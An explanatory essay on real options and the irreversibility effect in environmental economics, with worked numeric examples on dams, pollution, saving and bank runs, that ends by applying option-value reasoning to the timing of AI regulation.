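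If the good price were $500 instead of $150, the NPV of building now would rise from $300 to $2,050, but waiting would still be better by the same $86. The firm will own the factory under either plan if the price rises, so the size of the rise doesn't affect the choice. The bad price does affect it. If the price could fall only to $70, the firm should build at once, even though after a fall the factory would be worth $770, slightly less than it cost.

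Economists call this the bad news principle, a name taken from the published version of Bernanke's article (1983). In *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, Maoz (2004) extends it to a firm whose profits can rise or fall in every period. A regulation that reduces profits only above the level at which the firm would invest anyway therefore lowers the project's value but does not change when the firm should invest.

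The principle covers only bad news that waiting would reveal in time. Bernanke notes that uncertainty does not affect the decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon. In his example, foreign energy producers have just formed a cartel, and firms in a country that imports energy can buy machines that use a lot of it or machines that save it. The right choice depends on whether the cartel lasts. Investment can collapse while firms wait to find out, even if buying machines looks better in every period than holding the money. Allan Drazen and Plutarchos Sakellaris add in *News About News* that investment also falls when firms hear that information may arrive sooner than expected.

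What counts as bad news depends on the action being considered. If a government is thinking of developing the valley in the earlier example, the bad news would be that the wild valley is worth 20. The expected loss from developing it by mistake is the valley's QOV of 3, more than the 2 the government would give up by waiting.

### Putting the two traditions together

Traeger works out how the environmental and financial approaches are related in general. In the valley example, developing now is worth 7, never developing is worth 4, and preserving now is worth 5 without learning and 8 with it. The NPV is therefore 7 − 4 = 3 and the QOV is 8 − 5 = 3. The simple option value (SOV), the gain from being able to develop later instead of never, is 5 − 4 = 1.

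The Dixit–Pindyck option value (DPOV) is the best value the government can get when it may act now or wait and learn before deciding, minus the best value it can get when it must act now or never. In the valley, these values are 8 and 7, so the DPOV is 1.

In the notation of the earlier model, with N(0) for the value of never developing, the definition of DPOV is

DPOV = max{V̂(0), V̂(1)} − max{N(0), V̂(1)}

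Under the QOV rule, the government should develop now only if the NPV exceeds QOV + SOV. In the valley, the NPV is 3 and QOV + SOV is 4, so the government should wait. Under the DPOV rule, it should wait whenever DPOV is positive, which gives the same answer here.

If DPOV is zero, being able to wait adds nothing, so the government should follow the ordinary rule of developing now if the NPV is positive and dropping the project if it is negative. DPOV can be zero even when the government should never develop, for example if research could only ever show that the valley should stay wild.

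Traeger's general formula connecting the measures can be written as

DPOV = max{0, QOV + SOV − max{0, NPV}}

The table applies it to the valley with different immediate gains from developing. QOV is 3 and SOV is 1 throughout.

| Immediate gain from developing | NPV | QOV + SOV | DPOV | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 4 | 4 | Wait |
| −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Wait |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Wait |
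| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | Develop now |

When the NPV is positive, DPOV measures how much better waiting is than developing now. When the NPV is negative, developing now is worse than giving up the project, so DPOV measures how much better waiting is than giving up. This is why DPOV does not rise when the NPV falls from 0 to −1.

If QOV alone exceeds the NPV, the government should wait, since SOV is never negative. But an NPV above QOV is not enough to justify acting now. With an immediate gain of 2.5, the NPV would be 3.5, which is more than QOV but less than QOV + SOV, so waiting would still be better.

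In the widget factory example, the SOV is large enough to change the decision. It is about $273, the NPV of waiting a year and then building regardless of the price. The QOV is about $114. Someone who compared only the QOV with the $300 NPV of building now would build now, but the two option values total about $386, so waiting is worth more.

Subtracting SOV from both sides of Traeger's first rule gives Bernanke's rule. NPV − SOV is the amount the firm loses by building a year later without learning anything (about $27), and QOV is the expected mistake. The two rules match when the decision-maker would go ahead later if no information came, as in both the factory and valley examples.

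### The dispute over equivalence

Hanemann noted in 1989 that QOV was distinct from the option value in Bernanke's article. Even so, Anthony Fisher, who had introduced QOV with Arrow, later argued that QOV and the Dixit–Pindyck value were formally equivalent. To show this, he put the benefits of preserving and developing land into Dixit and Pindyck's formulas in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997; journal version 2000). He hoped the equivalence would let environmental economists borrow results from the much larger literature on investment.

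The valley example shows where the proof fails. In Fisher's version, the option value is the larger of 7 and 8, minus the larger of 7 and 5, which is 8 − 7 = 1. Fisher cancelled the 7s, the value of developing now, because they appear in both parts. That left 8 − 5 = 3, which is QOV. But a term inside a maximum cannot be cancelled this way. Without learning, the government's best choice is to develop now, so the second maximum is 7 rather than 5.

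Mensink and Requate (2005) pointed out the error in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split DPOV into QOV and a "pure postponement value", which is the effect of delay when nobody learns anything. In the valley, the pure postponement value is 5 − 7 = −2 and the QOV is 3, so the DPOV is 3 − 2 = 1. Their formula assumes that the decision-maker would act now if the choice were now or never, but would wait if waiting brought information.

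Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, responded to an earlier version of this criticism. They found that Fisher had missed that the two values differ if the decision-maker would invest at once without learning, and that Mensink and Requate had missed that the values can be equal if the decision-maker would hold off even without learning. Traeger gives an example where they are equal, in which a project costs 1 and pays either 2 or nothing with equal probability, so its NPV and SOV are both zero. All the value of waiting then comes from learning, and QOV equals DPOV.

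Fisher conceded in 2005 that quasi-option value (QOV) and the option value in finance are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) later gave the general relationship between them. Some texts still equate them. The OECD chapter on QOV cites Traeger's distinction near the beginning, but its conclusion describes QOV as the same as the option value in finance.

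The remaining disagreement is about which measure is more useful. The 2015 paper recommends DPOV, because QOV leaves out the benefits a decision-maker gives up by waiting and gives the wrong answer when used alone. Traeger agrees that DPOV is the more direct decision rule, but thinks QOV and SOV explain a decision better, since they separate the value of learning from the effect of delay. This separation is useful when people disagree about whether research will produce anything, because that disagreement affects QOV but not SOV.

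### When there is a real option

A decision that someone can postpone is not always a real option. The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal set out the conditions for a real option in 2004. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, summarises them as a credible right to act later, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision when the time comes. The valley example shows why each condition matters.

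Suppose that before the second period the government might lose the right to develop the valley, perhaps because a court protects the land permanently. Preserving is worth 8 if the government keeps the right and 4 if it loses it, while developing now is worth 7. If the chance of losing the right is more than 25 per cent, the government should develop now. Rivals who may act first can similarly weaken the right to act later.

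The holder of a call option can lose no more than the price of the option, but someone who delays a decision may suffer other losses while waiting. Suppose the undammed river has a one-in-ten chance of a flood in the first period that would cost 15, and the dam would prevent it. Waiting then costs another 1.5 on average, which is more than the DPOV of 1, so the government should build the dam. The loss is bounded in Tewari's example of a firm that tries out an AI system in a small pilot, because the firm can abandon the pilot and lose no more than it costs.

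Finally, the later decision has to depend on what people learn. If officials would develop the valley in the second period whatever the research showed, preserving it now would be worth only 5, and they would do better to develop immediately. If they promised to reconsider the project but would never approve it, preserving it now would be worth 4, the same as never developing.

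## When better information does not call for more caution

In the valley example, the prospect of learning never makes the government more willing to develop. That result depends on three assumptions: the government develops the whole valley or none of it, developing now affects the future only by removing a choice, and the information arrives whatever the government does. When these assumptions change, the irreversibility effect can weaken, vanish or reverse.

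### From all or nothing to more or less

Many real choices are a matter of degree, such as how much of a valley to flood or how much coal to burn. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out how learning affects such choices. He first confirmed that if the only options are to take a totally irreversible step or to keep everything open, better information never favours the step, whatever form the benefits take.

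He then considered a planner who can pave any share of a tract of farmland for highways. Nobody can turn a highway back into a farm, but the planner can pave more later, after learning more about what farms and highways are worth. Here too, the prospect of better information never leads the planner to pave more now, and usually leads the planner to pave less.

Suppose the last hectare the planner is thinking of keeping will be worth either 6 more as farmland than as highway in the next period or 4 less, with equal chances. Without information, the planner would leave it as farmland, for an average gain of 1. With information, the planner would leave it in the good case and pave it in the bad one, for an average gain of 3. The information makes keeping the hectare more attractive, so the planner paves less now. As in the all-or-nothing case, news that could not change the later decision has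 no effect on the first one.

### Epstein's condition

Epstein also found a general test for whether better information raises or lowers the first choice. Let x be the first decision, y the later one and z the unknown state of the world. By the time of the later decision, the decision-maker gives each possible state zᵢ a probability πᵢ. The best payoff they can then expect is

J(x, π) = max over y of Σ πᵢ U(x, y, zᵢ)

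where U is the payoff and y has to be one of the choices that x has left open. The test looks at ∂J/∂x, the amount that a slightly larger x adds to this payoff, and at how that amount varies with the beliefs π:

- if ∂J/∂x is convex in π, better information leads to a larger x, or leaves it unchanged;
- if ∂J/∂x is concave in π, better information leads to a smaller x, or leaves it unchanged;
- if it is neither, the direction depends on the particular risk and the particular information.

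Curvature matters because better information spreads out people's later beliefs without changing their average. For example, the valley survey that is right 90 per cent of the time turns a 20 per cent chance that the valley is valuable into either about 69 per cent or about 3 per cent. If ∂J/∂x is convex in beliefs, this spread raises its average, by Jensen's inequality, so a slightly larger x becomes more worthwhile and the best x rises. If ∂J/∂x is concave, the best x falls.

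In the farmland example, x is the land the planner keeps. The later benefit of keeping one more hectare is the larger of zero and its expected advantage as farmland. This benefit is convex in beliefs, so learning favours keeping land. If x instead measures the irreversible step, such as the area paved, the irreversibility effect requires ∂J/∂x to be concave.

### When learning leads to a larger irreversible step

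The farmland example passes the test because paving affects the next period only by limiting what the planner can do then. Economists call such a problem separable. In other problems, the first decision also makes people better or worse off later, whatever they choose then.

Epstein's example is saving. Spending money is irreversible, and it leaves less for later. Suppose someone has $100 to spend over three years. Money left over from the first year keeps its value. Money left over from the second year has to go into an asset that is equally likely to return four times the investment or a quarter of it. Should this person spend less in the first year if they will find out the return before investing?

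The answer depends on their relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they spend more. Doubling their spending halves the value of an extra dollar if the coefficient is 1 and cuts that value to a quarter if it is 2. The table gives first-year spending, calculated from Epstein's formula without discounting the future.

| Relative risk aversion | Spending in year one, without learning | Spending in year one, with learning |
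|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $28.1 | $26.2 |
| 1 | $33.3 | $33.3 |
| 2 | $28.9 | $29.7 |

Learning gives the person a reason to save more for the second year, when they will know how best to use the money. But it also makes them better off on average in the later years, so they have less need to save. The first effect is stronger when the coefficient is below 1, and the second when it is above 1. In the bottom row, the prospect of learning leads to a larger irreversible step, even though the information is worth having.

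Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that has to order machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers after learning more. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm orders fewer machines when it expects to learn more, and adjusts later by hiring. If workers are of little use without machines, it orders more machines so that it can expand if the price is high.

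Economists disagree about how often the irreversibility effect fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds more widely than Epstein's results suggest. They define it as a move towards the first choice that leaves the most flexibility, and point out that which choice does so can depend on the details of the problem. On that view, a firm that orders extra machines so that it can expand may still be preserving its flexibility.

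They also stress that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary. In 1984, Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont published an example in which neither a similar condition nor the irreversibility effect held. Narain and colleagues changed one of the benefit functions in that example, and the effect returned although the condition still failed. So if a problem fails such a test, the effect is not guaranteed, but it may still occur.

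The two sides are closer on the saving problem. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) accept that the effect fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning that they are reluctant to vary their consumption between periods. In Epstein's model this elasticity is 1 divided by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, so a low elasticity means a high coefficient. Their earlier paper called the cases of failure special and probably unimportant in practice. That is hard to accept for the saving problem, because many economists put the coefficient above 1.

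### When reversal is costly but possible

In the farmland example, no amount of money will turn a highway back into a farm. Many other harms can be undone at a cost. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, studied what happens when reversing a decision is costly rather than impossible.

They confirm that better information always reduces the irreversible step when there is a hard limit and benefits are separable. When there is instead a cost that rises smoothly, the effect may disappear. In one of their examples, an investor buys some assets, learns more about their returns, and then pays a transaction cost to adjust the holdings. If the cost depends only on the size of the adjustment, and there is no limit on holdings, learning does not affect the first purchase. The investor wants to make the same adjustment after the same news whatever the initial holdings, so no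 starting position makes the news more useful than another.

They also rework Arrow and Fisher's model as a forest whose owner can fell some trees now and some later. They replace the ban on replanting with two costs, one that depends on how much the owner fells later and one that depends on how much forest is left. If both costs are quadratic, so that each further unit raises the marginal cost by the same amount, learning makes no difference here either to how much the owner fells now. With other cost curves, learning can lead the owner to fell either fewer or more trees now.

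Salanié and Treich explain the general pattern by how much harm later mistakes do. A better-informed person makes fewer mistakes, and so can more easily accept a first choice that makes mistakes more harmful. Learning favours preserving the valley because that leaves the government with a later decision it could get wrong, whereas flooding the valley leaves nothing to decide. When reversal is possible but costly, either first choice can make later mistakes more harmful.

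They also prove that for most payoff functions, whether learning calls for a larger or smaller first step depends on the particular risk and the particular information. Harms that people can repair at a high cost may therefore justify caution for other reasons, but anyone who appeals to the irreversibility effect has to show how the cost of repair rises with the size of the first step.

### Prudence and harms that build up

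Many environmental and health risks come from exposure that accumulates, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people should cut such exposure sooner if scientists will later learn how harmful it is.

In their model, people consume an amount c₁ of a possibly toxic good now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of the first amount remains in the environment, so the later exposure is δc₁ + c₂. Each unit of exposure does an unknown amount of damage, x. Before choosing c₂, people hear the results of research on x. They choose c₁ to maximise

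u(c₁) + E[max over c₂ of E v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))]

where u and v are the utility of consumption in the two periods. The inner expectation uses what people believe after the research, and the outer one averages over its possible results. This problem is not separable, because consumption now does damage later even if people stop consuming altogether.

The answer depends on two properties of v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike risk (each prime stands for a derivative). Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which the economist Miles Kimball introduced in 1990, measures how strongly people want to save more when their future income becomes riskier.

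Better research again has two opposite effects. It allows people to match their later consumption to the danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back now. The strength of this effect depends on A. But it also means that their later exposure will vary with the results, so from today's point of view their future is less certain. Prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now, and the strength of this effect depends on P. The second effect wins if

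P ≥ 2A

at every level of consumption. When relative risk aversion is a constant γ, A is γ/s and P is (γ + 1)/s at consumption s, and the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. Better information then calls for less exposure now if γ is below 1, makes no difference if it is exactly 1, and calls for more exposure now if it is above 1. These are the same dividing lines as in Epstein's saving problem.

The condition is stricter than prudence, and stricter even than absolute risk aversion that falls as people become richer, which requires only P ≥ A. If absolute risk aversion is constant, P equals A and the condition fails. Gollier and colleagues note that published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high average return on shares compared with bonds would require a γ of around 30.

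They prove that P ≥ 2A determines whether better research calls for less exposure now in three cases: if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if v belongs to a family of standard utility functions that includes those with constant relative or absolute risk aversion. For any other utility function, there is one risk for which better research calls for less exposure now and another for which it calls for more. Narain and colleagues object that this makes the condition sufficient but not necessary. Both claims can be right, because the condition is necessary for the effect to hold for every possible piece of research, but the effect may hold without it in a particular case.

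So far, people in the model can remove the toxic stock later if it proves dangerous, because c₂ can be negative. Gollier and colleagues then add an irreversibility constraint that requires c₂ to be at least zero, so the stock can shrink only through natural decay. If P ≥ 2A and one of the three cases applies, better research still reduces current exposure. If P < 2A, the constraint and the research can have opposite effects on current exposure.

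The next table shows how this works with the numbers from their simulation. Consumption comes on top of a fixed income of 100, and 90 per cent of the first amount, c₁, stays in the environment. Damage per unit is 1.15 or 0.8, with equal probability. Research will either raise the probability of the higher figure to 70 per cent or lower it to 30 per cent. The entries are the best values of c₁, calculated from their equations.

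| Relative risk aversion | No research | Research, removable stock | Research, irreversible stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The paper's text gives 4 instead of 2.3 for the removable stock in the top row, but the direction of the effect is the same. In every row, irreversibility lowers consumption when people expect research. In the middle row, it is the only reason for caution, because research alone would not change consumption. In the bottom row, it removes most of the increase that research would otherwise cause, but people still consume slightly more than they would if they expected to learn nothing.

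Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may explain why William Nordhaus and others found that the prospect of learning has little or no effect on how far countries should cut emissions now. Many climate models use logarithmic utility, which corresponds to the middle row, and leave out any irreversibility constraint. In 1997, Alistair and David Ulph found that the prospect of learning can justify higher emissions today in a textbook model of global warming, even with such a constraint. Gollier and Treich reviewed these results and concluded that the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" once the other effects are taken into account.

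### Learning by doing

The original model assumes that information comes with time alone. Sometimes it comes only from developing the land, as when a company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. J. R. Miller and F. Lad, and separately A. Myrick Freeman, showed in 1984 that in such cases it is best to develop at least a small part of the land at once.

Changing this one assumption reverses the ranking of the choices in the valley. Suppose the benefits are the same as before, but the government learns what preserved land is worth only if it develops some of the valley, however little.

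Preserving everything is then worth 5, as it was without learning, and developing everything is still worth 7. If the government develops 1 per cent as a trial, that part yields 7 per unit and the rest is worth 8 per unit, because the government can use what it has learned, for a total of 7.99. Waiting, which was the best choice when information came with time, is now the worst of the three.

A trial this small is unlikely to reveal everything. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) instead assume that the chance of learning rises in proportion to the share developed, and that information may also arrive without any development. The table applies their model to the valley. In the last row, the chance of learning is 60 per cent with no development and rises steadily to 100 per cent as the government develops more.

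| How the government learns | Value of preserving everything | Value of developing everything | Best plan and its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to learn by waiting | 8 | 7 | Preserve everything, 8 |
| Any trial reveals everything | 5 | 7 | Develop the smallest possible part, almost 8 |
| Chance of learning equals the share developed | 5 | 7 | Develop 83 per cent, 7.08 |
| 60 per cent chance of learning by waiting | 6.8 | 7 | Develop everything, 7 |
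| 60 per cent chance by waiting, more with a trial | 6.8 | 7 | Develop 58 per cent, 7.21 |

The third row shows that the value of a trial depends heavily on how much a small one can reveal. If the government has to develop most of the valley to have a good chance of learning, little of the valley is left where it can use what it learns, and the trial is worth hardly more than full development.

Attanasi and Montesano use the term "testing value" for the gain from being able to learn by developing, on top of any information that arrives by itself. In the last row it is 7.21 − 7, or 0.21. In this case, the government would develop the whole valley if waiting were the only source of information, but the possibility of a trial leads it to keep 42 per cent undeveloped until it has had a chance to learn more.

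A trial can have the opposite effect when the government loses little by waiting. If developing yields only 1 now instead of 2, a government with a 60 per cent chance of learning by waiting would preserve the whole valley. If it can also learn from a trial, it does best to develop about 17 per cent. Learning by doing can therefore increase or reduce development, depending on what the government would have done without the option of a trial.

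All these figures assume that a trial on 1 per cent of the land puts only 1 per cent of its value at risk. If clearing a few hectares could wipe out a species that lives throughout the valley, even the smallest trial might cause the whole loss. The case for a trial is strongest when its damage is proportional to its size and its results apply to the rest of the land.

With learning by doing, information comes from both waiting and use, so how fast companies and governments should deploy AI in that case is a separate question.

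### When other people react to the news

In every example so far, information is at worst useless, because a single decision-maker can always ignore it. Information can be harmful when several people receive the same news and each can respond irreversibly.

A bank run is a simple example. Suppose depositors leave their money in a bank as long as they think there is at least a 60 per cent chance that it is sound, and they put that chance at 70 per cent. Without further news, they stay and the bank survives. Suppose instead that an auditor will publish whether the bank is sound. There is a 30 per cent chance that the report is bad, in which case everyone withdraws and the bank closes for good. The audit reduces the bank's chance of survival from 100 to 70 per cent, even though it is accurate and the depositors understand it correctly.

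Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, models situations of this kind, including revolts and sovereign defaults. He makes four main assumptions:

- failure is absorbing, meaning that it is permanent and nobody receives anything afterwards;
- everyone updates their beliefs correctly and ends up with the same beliefs;
- behaviour changes abruptly when beliefs cross a threshold, and on the bad side of it there is a definite risk of failure in each period;
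- the people involved choose beforehand how precise the public information will be, and nobody can secretly obtain more.

Kirk concludes that precise information makes collapse more likely, and that people who want the system to survive should choose to know less. This follows if they start on the safe side of the threshold, as the depositors do. If the depositors had thought the bank had only a 50 per cent chance of being sound, then without an audit they would have withdrawn their money, and publishing the truth would have raised the bank's chance of survival from zero to 50 per cent.

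Kirk states the result more broadly because he treats the chance of survival as a concave function of beliefs on both sides of the threshold, but a function that jumps upwards at a threshold is not concave. He also judges outcomes by survival alone, though closing an unsound bank early might be better if it would otherwise go on losing its depositors' money.

Even in this narrower form, the result means that the argument for waiting can't simply assume quasi-option value is never negative. That is true for a government that decides alone, but the value can be negative when other people may react to new information by destroying what the government was trying to keep.

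### Conditions for the effect

Someone who argues that the prospect of learning justifies holding back from an irreversible step should be able to show that:

- useful information will arrive before the later decision, and some of it could change that decision;
- the information will come without taking the step, and a small trial would not provide it sooner at an acceptable risk;
- there is a hard limit on undoing the step, or the cost of undoing it rises in a way that favours a smaller step;
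- the choice is all or nothing, or the step affects later welfare only by limiting later choices; if it also does so directly, as with a toxic stock, people's preferences must meet a condition such as P ≥ 2A, or irreversibility must be strong enough to outweigh them;
- nobody else will respond to the information by destroying the option;
- holding back does not require an irreversible commitment of its own, such as sunk spending on protection.

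## Protective measures can be irreversible too

The government in the valley example protects the land by leaving it alone, but most protection requires building or buying something. A country that wants to stop burning coal needs other power stations, and it cannot get back the money it spends on them if coal later proves less harmful than scientists feared.

Deciding when to cut pollution involves two irreversibilities, which favour opposite choices. Some pollution stays in the environment for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but owners cannot recover what they spend on some cleaner equipment, which is a reason to wait. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, credit this distinction to Charles Kolstad's 1996 work. They cite a 1992 estimate that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for 500 years on average,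 and contrast this with the massive investment needed to switch power stations from coal to gas.

AI policy involves the same conflict. A company may release a system it cannot recall, and a government may pass a law its successors find hard to repeal.

### When doing nothing is the irreversible step

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied a case where failing to act is the irreversible mistake. Nutrients from sewage feed algae in a lake, and the trout decline. The trout may recover, perhaps after many years, if the pollution stops early enough. But if it goes on too long, another species may replace them, and the trout may never return even once the water is clean.

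In their model, an environmental authority decides in each of three periods whether to control the pollution, for example by building a treatment plant. If it controls the pollution and then learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the pollution resume. If it does nothing and the lake passes the point of no return, later controls cannot help. The prospect of learning therefore favours early control. If the lake is already beyond recovery, however, that may be a reason to do nothing.

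They also show how to correct a calculation that ignores learning. The correction to the value of acting now is

(value of later information if the authority acts now) − (value of later information if it does not)

In the original valley model, the second term is the quasi-option value (QOV) of leaving the land alone, and the first is zero because nothing is left to decide once the valley is flooded. For the lake, the sign depends partly on how the treatment plant's cost is split between building and running it. If most of the cost is for running it, the authority can save that money by closing the plant after good news, so the first term is large. If nearly all the cost is for building it, the authority would keep the plant running whatever it learned, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is large if the lake can recover from a few more years of pollution, and close to zero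 if it cannot.

### Which effect was stronger in the climate models

During the 1990s, economists applied this reasoning to greenhouse gases and reached different answers, largely because they made different assumptions about damage and uncertainty.

Robert Pindyck treated a cut in emissions as an investment that a government can make at any time, and assumed that the social cost of a given amount of pollution changes unpredictably. As Saphores and Carr report, he found that more uncertainty about this cost is a reason to delay the investment, so an analyst who ignores the uncertainty will favour the environment too much. In his model, the sunk cost of cutting emissions had the stronger effect.

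The investment threshold derived earlier helps explain this result. Suppose an industry emits a million tonnes of a pollutant each year, every tonne in the environment does $1 of damage a year, and 1 per cent of the stock decays annually. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, each tonne does $20 of damage over its lifetime, and ending the emissions permanently is worth $500 million. Under the ordinary rule, the government should end them if the cost is below $500 million. If the damage per tonne has a volatility of 20 per cent and no expected growth, the threshold is twice the sunk cost, so the government should act now only if the cost is below $250 million.

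If the pollutant decayed at 16 per cent a year instead, each tonne would do only $5 of damage, and the two limits would fall to $125 million and $62.5 million. Slower decay therefore makes early action more valuable, but it does not change the threshold of two, because each tonne does the same damage however much is already there. Past emissions then do not affect what is worth doing later, so emitting more today removes no later choice the government would want.

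Kolstad used two-period models, as did Alistair and David Ulph in 1997. According to Saphores and Carr, both studies found that the irreversibility effect depends on technical assumptions about the planner's preferences and about how learning reduces uncertainty. The Ulphs left out sunk investment, so their finding that learning can justify higher emissions today does not depend on the cost of power stations.

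Saphores and Carr add that Kolstad seems to have used a strict definition of irreversibility. If "irreversible" means only that people cannot take gas back out of the air, this limit affects today's decision only if later news might make them want to remove some. It has no effect if the worst news would only lead them to emit less, because they could still do that.

Saphores and Carr's own model includes both irreversibilities. A planner can make one permanent cut in emissions, at a sunk cost, whenever it chooses. The stock of pollution decays but also fluctuates randomly, and the planner's loss rises more than proportionally with the stock. The planner learns about the stock over time, whether or not it has made the cut.

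Without random fluctuations, being able to delay has no value in two cases. If the stock is growing and the cut costs little compared with the damage, the planner should cut at once. If the stock is already shrinking, waiting reduces the benefit of the cut but not its cost, so the planner should cut now or never. The Hells Canyon study reached a similar conclusion about the dam.

When fluctuations are small, the two irreversibilities have opposing effects, and either can be stronger. When fluctuations are large enough, the planner should cut emissions immediately. Larger fluctuations increase the value of waiting for news, but they also raise the expected damage, because an unusually high stock adds more harm than an unusually low one removes.

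Their formulas show how strong this second effect can be. Suppose the planner's loss grows with the square of the stock, the interest rate is 4 per cent, and 0.2 per cent of the stock decays each year. In the version where fluctuations are proportional to the stock, 10 per cent volatility raises the expected benefit of a cut by 29 per cent, and 20 per cent volatility multiplies it by 11. At about 21 per cent, the expected benefit becomes infinite, so no fixed cost could justify waiting.

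These figures are hard to apply to carbon dioxide, because the amount in the atmosphere rises steadily by less than 1 per cent a year and fluctuates far less than that model requires. The damage it will do is much less certain, but the model treats how damage depends on the amount as known. The model shows that uncertainty can favour early action even when the equipment is a sunk cost, but it does not establish that this is true for the climate.

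### Comparing the two mistakes

A decision-maker who faces both irreversibilities can compare the costs of two mistakes, which are protecting against a harm that turns out to be minor and failing to protect against one that turns out to be serious. The cost of each depends on how much of it is permanent and on how long people take to notice the mistake and correct it:

- cost of needless protection, C = spending that nobody can recover + yearly cost × years until people notice and stop;
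- cost of harmful delay, W = permanent damage + yearly damage × years until people notice and act.

If p is the chance that the harm is serious, protecting now is better when pW > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C/(C + W)

This simple version ignores interest. It also assumes that if the harm is serious, people will pay for the protection sooner or later, so its cost does not affect the comparison in that case.

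Suppose a treatment plant for the lake costs 10 to build and 1 a year to run. If the lake is in danger, pollution does 2 of damage a year, and losing the trout costs another 40. The table shows how the result changes with repair cost and detection speed.

| Case | C | W | Treat now if the chance of serious harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout lost for ever, both mistakes noticed after 5 years | 15 | 50 | 23% |
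| The same, but people can restore the trout for 10 | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| Trout restorable for 10, harmful delay noticed after 1 year | 15 | 12 | 56% |
| Trout lost for ever, needless treatment noticed only after 20 years | 30 | 50 | 38% |

Needless protection may be harder to notice than harmful delay. If a lake stays healthy after a town builds a treatment plant, it might have stayed healthy anyway, and the town cannot tell by watching the water. The town would need research on the lake, or a similar lake without a plant to compare it with.

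### Delaying AI legislation

*The Value of Waiting* (Will Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses real options to argue against passing AI laws early. On this view, a law passed today has to be worth more than the flexibility it gives up. Rinehart also argues that when technology moves faster than law, this is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise.

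Suppose a law would cost 10, none of it recoverable, and would prevent 30 of harm if a particular AI risk is serious. There is a 40 per cent chance that it is, so passing the law now is worth 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2. If the government waits, it will learn whether the risk is serious, but the law will then prevent only 25 of harm. The government will pass it only if the risk is serious, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (25 − 10) = 6. Rinehart is therefore right under these assumptions, because waiting is worth more than passing the law now.

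The answer changes if harm builds up faster. If a later law could prevent only 15 of harm instead of 25, waiting would be worth 2, the same as acting now. Rinehart's main reply is that the public already has protection in the meantime. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. A model by the economist Joshua Gans gives this some support, because liability after the event does better than restrictions in advance in many of its scenarios. But a court can order compensation only if the victims can show who harmed them and the company can pay, which is least likely for the largest and most permanent harms.

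In Rinehart's argument, the irreversible part of regulating is mainly the commitment to a rule that may prove wrong. AI companies make irreversible commitments too, for example when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. While the government waits to regulate, it and the companies learn from how people use AI, but users and the wider public often suffer the harm. Rinehart concedes that waiting also hurts business, because the government's option to regulate later leaves companies uncertain about future rules. By Bernanke's reasoning about investment, some of them may then postpone their own irreversible spending.

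The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the government will be able to act later. In the example, waiting is better than acting now only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the government can pass the law when it needs to. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Bhagyashree Garekar (2026) judged in September that significant American safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but any bill will have to survive a presidential veto, as Juan Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute.

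If only a major incident can produce a law, the government may learn what it needs to know from the harm that the law should have prevented. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects the answers to arrive too late. To the extent that he is right, waiting to legislate has little QOV. Rinehart himself writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). But detection depends on test results and incident reports, which companies may not supply unless a law requires them to.

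### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI accept much of the case against early regulation but think governments must work to keep that option open. They propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now and build up the information, staff and legal authority to regulate well later.

Their argument starts from four assumptions. AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did may arrive within ten years. Its abilities, benefits and risks are very uncertain. Because it will be so important militarily, it will need some government oversight. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that starts building them only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

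Most of their measures provide information. These include reports to government on the most capable models, published safety policies, protection for whistleblowers, government testing and independent audits. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want better protection against theft of model weights, because a developer can delay releasing a dangerous model only if nobody else already has the weights.

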